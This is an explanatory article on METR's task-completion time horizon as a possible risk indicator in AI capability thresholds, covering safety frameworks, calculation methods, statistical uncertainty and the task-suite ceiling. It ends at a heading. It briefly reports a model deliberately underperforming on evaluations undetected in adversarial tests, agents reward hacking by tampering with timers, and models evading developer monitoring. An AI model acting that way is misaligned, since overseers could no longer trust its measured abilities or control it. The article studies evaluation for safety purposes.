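# Task-completion time horizon as a general risk indicator in AI capability thresholds

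## Capability thresholds and the proposal to use task length

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which the developer of an AI model, or a regulator, must test the model further, add safeguards or stop. Most current thresholds are domain-specific, meaning each covers one kind of harm, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. A time horizon is a more general measure. It is the length of task, counted in the time a human expert would need, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A single time horizon covers many kinds of work, which raises the question of whether task length could serve some or all of the purposes of domain-specific thresholds.

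### Where the thresholds came from

The companies that build the most capable models publish their thresholds in safety frameworks. The first frameworks date from late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) that December. By mid-2025, more than a dozen companies had frameworks, after signing commitments at the Seoul AI summit.

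The developers were all preparing for models that did not exist yet. An aviation regulator can cap the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour because there is good data on how aircraft fail. No such data exists for AI, as the Forum pointed out in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Developers could also have based thresholds on the amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to harm. Capabilities looked like a workable compromise because they were more closely related to harm than computing power was, and easier to measure than the probability of a disaster.

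The resulting rules have an if-then form, in which a company commits in advance to having certain protections in place if a model can do a certain thing. In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research group on AI governance. GovAI also credits such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

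The rules have become less mechanical since then. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released a third version of its policy, which separates what the company plans to do regardless from industry-wide recommendations that it will not promise to follow alone. In the July 2026 text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and says that developers should instead make "a strong argument" for safety. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. A time-horizon threshold would therefore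 compete with written judgements, few of which have a pass mark.

### From threat model to threshold

Developers derive a domain-specific threshold from a threat model, which describes how an AI capability could lead to a harm, including the actors, steps and conditions involved. An analyst can start from a catastrophe, such as the release of a pathogen, and work back to what AI might contribute, or start from something a model can do and work forward to who might abuse it. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a risk its own thresholds only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm and evaluations that closely track it. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.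 It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Misuse risk is the risk that a person uses an AI system to cause harm. Autonomy risk is the risk of harm from AI systems acting without human direction, including runaway automation of AI research and AI systems sustaining themselves outside human control. The same skill can contribute to both risks. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), written as the company prepared its Astra model for release, describes one set of safeguards against malicious users and another against the model itself taking unauthorised actions. Both were needed because Astra could break into computers.

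For misuse, the central idea is uplift, the increase in what a person can do with AI help compared with other available tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) breaks an uplift threshold into parts, including the actor, the comparison baseline and the amount of help that counts. Anthropic's current threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons is typical. It covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them with potentially catastrophic results. OpenAI's equivalent uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, while in 2025 Anthropic used online resources from 2023 and assumed attackers had funding and up to a year. "Significantly" has no agreed meaning, and the Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgement.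 Advice alone may also not be enough, since an attacker still needs a laboratory and materials.

OpenAI's highest threshold for cyberattack, Critical, depends on how much a model can do without people. A model meets it if it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws, at every level of severity, in many well-defended real-world critical systems with no human intervention. A model also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. In September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI judged to have met this threshold.

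Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can also be met in two ways. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of the human cost. The second is that AI progress reaches twice both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible main cause. In the company's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain, so a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate, because twice the input to research need not produce twice the progress.

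This last threshold is hard to check even with unusual access. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in several plausible ways. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR claimed that AI might be speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of two, which is the factor in Anthropic's threshold.

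### What a time horizon is

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability, such as 50% or 80%. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the agent's successes and failures on a fixed suite of tasks, mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to the introduction to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the METR researchers behind the measure.

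A time horizon of almost five hours refers to the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes a human, though many people take it to mean that the agent can work unattended for that long. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a five-hour task may take an agent far less time. An agent can also run for a very long time without having a long horizon. METR gives the example of a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, which count as a one-hour task done a thousand times because a thousand people could work on them in parallel. A long task in METR's sense is one that people cannot easily divide, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes the next fault. The human in the comparison is also new to the particular work, more like a freelance contractor than an employee who knows the project.

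### Why one general number appeals

Domain-specific testing takes a lot of work. For the biological threshold alone, the Forum lists five groups of abilities to check, from reasoning about new threats to carrying out biological research autonomously. It recommends a mix of benchmarks, attempts by specialists to get dangerous help from the model, and uplift studies that compare people with and without the model. No single result is likely to establish whether a model has reached the threshold, and the Forum says it is still unclear which combination would. A developer also needs separate testing programmes for cyberattack and AI research. OpenAI gave more frequent releases as one reason for revising its framework in 2025, and said it wanted evaluations that scale, validated by occasional deeper investigations.

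The tests also become less useful over time. OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on a set of hacking exercises between August and November 2025, according to *Exclusive: New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk* (Axios, 2025). By September 2026, Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also worried that the answers had leaked into the model's training data, so it built a replacement test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and had experts try the model against a hardened browser and operating system.

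By comparison, a time horizon seems to take little effort to measure. METR runs an agent about a thousand times and typically needs at least one to two weeks, including time to check for runs where the agent got the score without doing the task. The same suite works for every model, and the result is expressed in hours, which an official can understand without knowing what ExploitBench is. A time horizon has no built-in maximum like a score of 100%, but in practice the suite runs out of hard tasks, and METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for the update published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

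A more substantive reason to use task length is that many threat models require a person or an AI to finish a long piece of work. Breaking into a hardened target requires finding a flaw, building an exploit and often chaining it with others. Replacing a research staff requires completing projects that take people weeks. OpenAI linked the rise in its models' hacking ability in 2025 partly to their working for longer on their own. Its framework also has a provisional category, Long-range Autonomy, for models that can carry out a long enough sequence of actions to realise a serious threat model without human direction. An agent that reliably fails at anything that would take an expert more than an hour cannot do such work alone, however much it knows.

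That argument is strongest for autonomy risk and for attacks that a model carries out from start to finish. It is much weaker for biological uplift, where a determined person can keep the work going and the model may only need to answer the questions that person is stuck on.

### Replace, supplement or trigger

People who suggest using time horizon as a risk indicator can mean three different things, each of which needs different evidence.

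The most ambitious proposal is to replace domain-specific thresholds with a single time-horizon threshold. A company or regulator would set a number of hours, and any model with a longer horizon would need strong safeguards, whatever its results in biology or hacking. This would work only if the models above the threshold were exactly the dangerous ones.

A second proposal is to supplement the existing thresholds with time horizon. Evaluators would keep the domain tests and use the horizon to help interpret them or decide which safeguards to ask for. The horizon would only have to add information that the domain tests lack. OpenAI's framework includes a similar idea about cyber risk: a model that combines hacking skill with long-range autonomy could evade the company's own monitoring, which would make OpenAI less able to track every other risk.

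The third is that horizon *triggers* domain tests. It would be a screening measurement, easier to run than the domain tests, whose result determines whether they are required. The Forum already assigns this modest role to training compute, which it considers at best an initial filter. A trigger has to meet only one of the two conditions for a replacement, which is that every dangerous model exceeds the line. Harmless models may exceed it too, since a false alarm leads to only one unnecessary round of testing.

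Five tests of a good indicator apply to all three proposals, though with different force.

1. It tracks the harm. When the number goes up the danger should go up, by some mechanism that a threat model can describe. A horizon that METR calculates from software tasks could rise while a model's usefulness to a bioterrorist stayed where it was.

2. It gives warning in time. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it released the model on 3 September. Horizons move quickly as well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later, at about twelve. A trigger that fails this test is useless even if it is otherwise accurate.

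3. It separates dangerous systems from harmless ones. Compute thresholds have trouble here, because they can miss small models with harmful abilities and swamp evaluators with large benign ones. Replacement depends heavily on this test. A trigger can do fairly badly on it, as long as the errors are false alarms.

4. It resists gaming. A developer could train on tasks that resemble the suite, or test with a poor scaffold to keep the number low. The model might also hold back. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra, in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection. OpenAI has this result from adversarial tests and did not report it as the model's ordinary behaviour, but any threshold that rests on a measured ability has the same weakness.

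5. Evaluators can measure it at the precision the decision needs. For Opus 4.6 the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of about twelve. Had a regulator drawn the line at a 40-hour working week, nobody could have said with confidence which side the model was on. Equal ratios may not be equal steps either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a tenfold increase. A rule that called for new tests at every doubling of the horizon would therefore allow very different gains in ability between one round and the next.

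## How a time horizon is calculated

METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve that relates how often an agent succeeds at tasks to how long skilled people take to finish them. The horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve gives a 50% or 80% success rate.

### The tasks

METR's original suite, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, had 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66, from SWAA (software atomic actions), take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one of them, the model picks which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97, from HCAST, cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and take between one minute and about 30 hours. The other seven, from RE-Bench, are open-ended machine learning research problems that take about eight hours each. METR wrote the SWAA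 tasks so that it could also measure models from before 2023, since HCAST has nothing much shorter than a minute.

The longer tasks resemble small pieces of professional work. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor.

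Each HCAST task consists of written instructions, some starting files and a program that scores the result between 0 and 1. Where partial scores are possible, METR sets a pass mark. Automatic scoring makes it practical to score the thousand or so runs that METR needs for each model, but it also restricts the suite to work that a program can check. The tasks must also be self-contained, so they need much less background knowledge than a typical task within a larger project. METR groups similar tasks, such as making a 3×3 crossword and a 5×5 one, into families. It gives each task in a large family less weight, because an agent that can do one can often do the others. METR keeps most of the tasks private so that developers do not train on them, even by accident.

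The next version of the suite, in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), had 228 tasks. METR added 73 from HCAST, removed 15 and changed 53. It usually removed or changed a task because the description confused people, agents could easily cheat on it, or the scoring program had an error. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

### Timing the humans

For most tasks, METR pays contractors to do the work and times them. The contractors are software engineers and specialists in machine learning or security, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. For the original suite, METR used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

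The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times contractors took in their successful attempts. If one contractor takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. One very slow contractor therefore has less influence on the task's length than if the ordinary average were used.

METR leaves out failed human attempts, though only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST tasks succeeded. If half of the people who try a task fail, the times of the other half probably make it look easier than it is. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with the failed attempts included, and they rose by 28–47%.

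The choice of people to time matters even more. METR compared contractors with the regular maintainers of its own software on a small set of real issues, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. METR uses the contractors' times because the agent also starts without knowing the project. At those ratios, an issue that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer only 7 to 24 minutes, so a two-hour horizon is a much smaller achievement compared with an experienced employee's work.

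When METR has no reliable human timings for a task, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks. This is most common for the longest tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

### Running the agent

Before the main test, METR tries the model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model can process. The runs are independent, so the agent cannot learn from an earlier attempt.

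The software used to run a model through the tasks can affect its measured horizon. In early 2026 METR moved from its own testing system, Vivaria, to Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute. On the same tasks, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Much of this could be due to chance, but the drop in o3's success rate was statistically significant, and METR suspects that its old scaffold suited o3 slightly better.

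After the runs, METR looks for reward hacks, in which an agent gets a good score without doing the task. For example, an agent told to speed up a program might tamper with the timer. METR searches the records with language models, with keywords and by hand. Several reviewers then check each suspicious run and correct its score if necessary. They also check whether the model failed only because it ran out of its token budget.

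### From successes to hours

The curve-fitting method comes from educational testing, where statisticians use people's answers to estimate both each person's ability and each question's difficulty. METR simplifies this by using the time humans take to complete a task as the measure of its difficulty. This works reasonably well, since *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that human time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

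METR's curve has the form

logit p(t) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p(t) is the agent's probability of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so the odds are even and p is 50%. Halving the task length adds β to the logit, which multiplies the odds by e^β. An agent with a high β goes from near-certain success to near-certain failure over a narrow range of task lengths.

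The formula becomes much simpler if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one. Going from h to a quarter of h takes two halvings, which together have to multiply the odds by four, so each halving doubles them. That makes β equal to ln 2, or about 0.69, and the odds are then h/t. The probability of success is

p = h/(h + t)

A hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would succeed on 94% of one-hour tasks (16/17), 80% of four-hour tasks (16/20), 67% of eight-hour tasks (16/24) and 29% of 40-hour tasks (16/56). Its success rate would fall to 5% only when tasks reached 304 hours, or more than seven working weeks. A 50% horizon of less than a week would therefore not be enough for a regulator to be fairly sure that an agent could not complete a week-long project.

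Real agents' results fit this simplified curve fairly closely. In 2025, METR found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of 50% horizons, which implies a slightly flatter curve. With that ratio, the imaginary agent would succeed on 92% of one-hour tasks and 31% of 40-hour tasks.

The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In Fithian's re-analysis, that assumption failed for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes but held fairly well for other tasks. Horizons from a more flexible curve did better in cross-validation, which means fitting a model to part of the data and testing it on the rest.

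### What the 50% hides

According to METR, a 50% success rate falls between two extremes, one where the agent has an even chance on every task and one where it always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its results on the remaining third varied from run to run.

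This pattern is common in METR's data. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites Fithian's finding that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Merlet Echavarría, also cited by Zhao, calculated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four. It was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. Under the simplified formula, it would be 5.3 times shorter if tasks of the same length were all equally hard for the agent, and no shorter if the agent either always or never solved any given task.

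Letting an agent retry a task often helps less than the 50% success rate suggests, because the agent will keep failing many tasks. But it can also succeed every time on particular tasks near its horizon. A harmful project made up of those tasks would be easier for the agent than its horizon implies.

The 80% horizon is particularly sensitive to differences in how hard tasks of the same length are for AI. Moss allowed for these differences in an analysis that Zhao describes, and the 80% horizon changed by about a factor of ten depending on whether it referred to a typical task or to the average over all tasks.

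### Do agents have a half-life?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why agents do worse on longer tasks. Suppose that an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. If it is constant, success decays with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays with time, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

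p = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks should succeed on 64% of two-hour tasks. Zhao reports that Ord found this relationship fit METR's 2025 data well.

Later analysts used a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change during a task by replacing t/h in the formula with (t/h)^k. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls during the task if k is less than 1. Hamilton estimated that k is between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord changed his mind in 2026, writing that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" and that their hazard falls during a task. On this view, an agent that has worked on a project for a few hours without failing is less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first.

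Zhao argued in November 2026 that METR's curve cannot support that conclusion. METR observes different tasks at each length, so the curve does not separate how the hazard changes within a task from how tasks differ from each other.

An agent's hazard can appear to fall as tasks get longer, even if it is constant for each kind of task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours for the agent, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent's overall success rate would be 55% on one-hour tasks, 25% on four-hour tasks and 12.5% on eight-hour tasks. Success drops by 45% over the first hour of task length, but by only about 16% for each extra hour between four and eight hours. The later drop is slower because the agent already fails almost all hard tasks at four hours, so nearly all its remaining successes are on easy ones.

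The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon limits which kinds of hazard could have produced METR's curve. If tasks can differ in this way and the ratio is below a quarter, the hazard could be falling, constant or rising. At exactly a quarter, Zhao's result rules out a falling hazard, and above a quarter it also rules out a constant one. METR's 2025 ratio was about a fifth, so all three remain possible.

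Repeated runs show how much tasks differ. An anonymous paper that Zhao cites used them to correct for those differences and estimated that the hazard rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's 2026 conclusion. But this correction also requires assuming that the early steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps would be as a short task.

Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which each step uses the previous result. The open model Qwen3-8B attempted 24-step chains and 48-step chains that began with the same 24 steps. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs on the short chains, but only 573 of 800 on the long ones. For a second open model, gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the shared steps fell by about 32 percentage points when the chain grew from 48 steps to 96. Much of the effect seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. These are small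 models on an artificial task, so the effect may differ in size for METR's agents. Still, the assumption failed in all four of Zhao's experiments, and METR usually couldn't detect such a failure from its data, which record only whether the agent finished the whole task.

### Why METR does not report a 99% horizon

The debate about hazards matters in practice at very high and very low success rates. The table below applies three curves to an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The falling-hazard curve uses k = 0.6, the low end of Hamilton's range.

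| Curve | Success at 40 hours | Success at 160 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified logistic | 29% | 9% | 4 hours | 10 minutes |
| Constant hazard | 18% | 0.1% | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes |
| Falling hazard | 30% | 6% | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds |

The 99% horizon varies by a factor of about 17, although the 50% horizon is the same. The disagreement is even larger for tasks of 160 hours (four working weeks), where the agent's chance of success is either about one in eleven or about one in a thousand. Which figure is right matters a great deal to someone worried about an agent finishing a month-long project on its own.

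METR does not report a 99% horizon, for several reasons. Measuring such a low failure rate would require many more tasks. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and makes the human completion times less reliable. The result would also depend heavily on choices of method and on faulty tasks. In a set of 100 tasks, one broken scoring program could by itself cause a 1% failure rate. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. But a decision about a highly reliable agent would require knowing the current 99% horizon, which cannot be calculated from its growth rate alone.

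### How fast horizons have grown

METR plots the 50% horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend to calculate the doubling time. Using data up to March 2025, it found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and it reported a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025.

*Time Horizon 1.1* gave a doubling time of 131 days, or about 4.3 months. This is shorter than seven months partly because it covers only models from 2023 onwards, a period for which the old suite gave 165 days. The rest of the difference comes mainly from the new tasks, which lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. When METR extended the calculation back to 2019, using the old results for the earliest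 models, the doubling time was still about seven months.

For models released since 2024, METR calculated a doubling time of 89 days. At that rate, time horizons grow about seventeenfold in a year, compared with sevenfold if they double every 4.3 months and a little over threefold if they double every seven months. In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues wrote that the capabilities that matter for AI research were still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

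Small changes in the doubling time have a large effect on forecasts. In 2025, METR extrapolated its trend and projected that horizons would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If horizons kept doubling every 4.3 months from the roughly twelve hours of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, they would reach 167 hours in mid-2027.

The doubling time is less sensitive than the horizons themselves to errors in the human times. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler tried several ways of handling uncertain human times, and each changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, METR may have had stronger contractors do the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and horizons seem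 to grow too slowly. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. A threshold at a fixed number of hours depends on the horizons themselves, so it benefits little from the steadier doubling time.

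## Statistical uncertainty and the ceiling of the task suite

METR publishes each time horizon with a 95% confidence interval. For Claude Opus 4.6, the upper end is about twelve times the lower end, even though the interval excludes several kinds of error. The interval is so wide because METR had few long tasks and the model was close to the suite ceiling, the task length above which a suite has too few unsolved tasks to measure an agent.

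### What the confidence interval covers

METR calculates the interval with a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would change if the data had come out differently. A program randomly draws task families from the suite, then tasks from those families, then some of the agent's attempts at each task, and it can draw the same item more than once. It then fits the curve to this sample to get a horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval. The samples differ only in which tasks they contain and how individual runs turned out, so the interval covers only those two sources of error.

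The choice of tasks is the larger source of uncertainty. METR's March 2026 note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* put its effect at a factor of two in either direction for many models. The suite's 228 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to 30 hours, so a few long tasks that happen to suit an agent can add hours to its horizon.

METR has made 34 of its tasks public, and without them Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from the open-ended research problems in RE-Bench. On four of these, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at optimisation, which the RE-Bench problems require. For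 most other models, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by no more than 10%.

Luck in individual runs matters less, because an agent's runs on the same task usually all succeed or all fail. For the same reason, METR would learn little by running each task twenty times instead of six. When METR changed its testing software and reran the original tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 289 minutes to 270. On the larger suite, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with one version of the software and 119 with the other.

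### Errors outside the interval

Other errors come from the decisions METR makes when turning its results into a published number. The table compares their effects on the 50% horizons of recent models. The estimates for the choice of tasks, the shape of the curve and random errors in human times are from METR's March note. The figures for repeated runs are from its software change, and the two for shared errors and failed attempts are from ErnestScribbler's re-analysis of the human times.

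| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | In the interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | Yes |
| Luck in individual runs | From 17% lower to 34% higher in repeat tests (the software also changed) | Yes |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower | No |
| Random errors in human times | About 30% lower, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible | No |
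| Human times all too long or all too short | A factor of 2.3 either way | No |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | No |
| Cheating and broken tasks | No general estimate | No |

The shape of the curve can distort a horizon. In an experiment in the March note, METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. An agent with those results would be strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon was 9 hours instead of 12.

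This happens because METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. If an agent fails a few of them, the curve has to flatten to fit those failures. A flatter curve also falls more slowly at the long end, where the suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain it, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon moves the other way, and in the experiment it almost doubled to more than two hours.

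Until 3 March 2026, METR's software mistakenly included a regularization term that penalized steep curves. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The penalty had also made the horizons of weak models too short, so progress had looked faster than it was.

METR then tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from the reasonable fits varied by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of two. A curve with the same steepness for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, but METR does not use this curve for its headline figures.

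Drew Nguyen and Fithian modified that shared-steepness curve to fit the range between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rises with task length. For some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the flat range would hardly affect a threshold set at several hours. But a horizon can fall outside its published interval if the curve has the wrong shape.

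The 80% horizon is no easier to estimate precisely than the 50% horizon, though a regulator might prefer it because it describes more dependable performance. METR's curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit an agent's easy tasks and hard tasks separately. METR (2026) acknowledged in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that an agent can end up with a lower 80% horizon after improving on tasks it rarely solves.

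Analysts disagree on the direction of the error. The alternative curves in the March note raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that the tenfold difference between a typical task and the average over all tasks makes METR's figures too high. Anyone drafting a legal threshold at 80% would first have to specify whether it refers to a typical task or to the average over all tasks.

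### Errors in the human times

METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, but METR often has only an expert estimate. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks have no usable human timing.

These errors do not fully cancel out. Some tasks rank among the longest only because someone overestimated how long they take, so the top-ranked tasks probably take less time on average than estimated. An agent that solves them then gets credit for longer work than it did.

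METR tried two corrections. In the first, it treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. In the second, it added more random error to the human times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to a hypothetical dataset with no error. This gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is shaky, since the same amount of added error had no effect in some simulations and more than doubled the horizon in others.

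If METR had used only private tasks and corrected for random errors in human time, neither of which is unreasonable, it would have estimated a time horizon of about 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6. That is almost exactly the lower end of the published interval.

ErnestScribbler found that including random uncertainty in the human times made the intervals only 14% wider. But if all the times were off in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3, and averaging over more tasks would not reduce that error. The regular maintainers of METR's software finished 5 to 18 times faster than its contractors, which is an even larger gap.

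The effect of cheating and broken tasks on the estimated horizon depends on the length of the tasks involved. If METR's reviewers had decided that Opus 4.6 cheated on its four improved RE-Bench tasks, its estimated horizon would probably have been several hours shorter, judging by what happened when METR left out the public tasks. A faulty scoring program on a very short task can instead lengthen the 50% horizon, because an undeserved failure there flattens the curve.

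### How the ceiling widened the intervals

METR's intervals narrowed when it added long tasks, then widened again with the next model.

| Model and suite | Lower end | 50% horizon | Upper end | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, original suite | 1.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 21 hours | 12 |
| Opus 4.5, Time Horizon 1.1 | 2.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 12 hours | 4 |
| Opus 4.6, Time Horizon 1.1 | 5.3 hours | 12 hours | 66 hours | 12 |

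The first two rows come from METR's January 2026 release. The last comes from Cotra, who works at METR and wrote two days after it corrected its regularization mistake. The extra tasks had made the interval for Opus 4.5 much narrower, but Opus 4.6, released in February, solved so many of them that it largely undid this improvement. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) called even the expanded suite "nearly saturated".

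A rough calculation shows why the ceiling makes long horizons hard to tell apart. Suppose that all 31 long tasks in the suite took a person 16 hours, and use the simplified curve in which an agent with a horizon of h hours succeeds on a t-hour task with probability h/(h + t). An agent with a 40-hour horizon would solve about 22 of the tasks (31 × 40/56), and an agent with an 80-hour horizon would solve about 26 (31 × 80/96). Doubling the horizon adds only about four solved tasks, while chance alone would typically move the count by two or three. Agents also tend to succeed or fail on related tasks together, which makes the two agents even harder to distinguish.

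On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It added no later model to the chart using that task suite. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 had no published horizons, and METR attributed such gaps to its limited capacity and its policy of publishing only estimates it can stand behind.

METR did not publish results from a harder suite until 20 November, more than six months after the notice. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about three and a half times in such a gap. During that time, a regulator with a 40-hour threshold could not have applied it reliably, because the suite could not adequately measure the models the regulator most needed to assess. A four-hour threshold would still have worked, since evaluators can tell that an agent is far above four hours without knowing how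 far.

### What the November 2026 suite repaired

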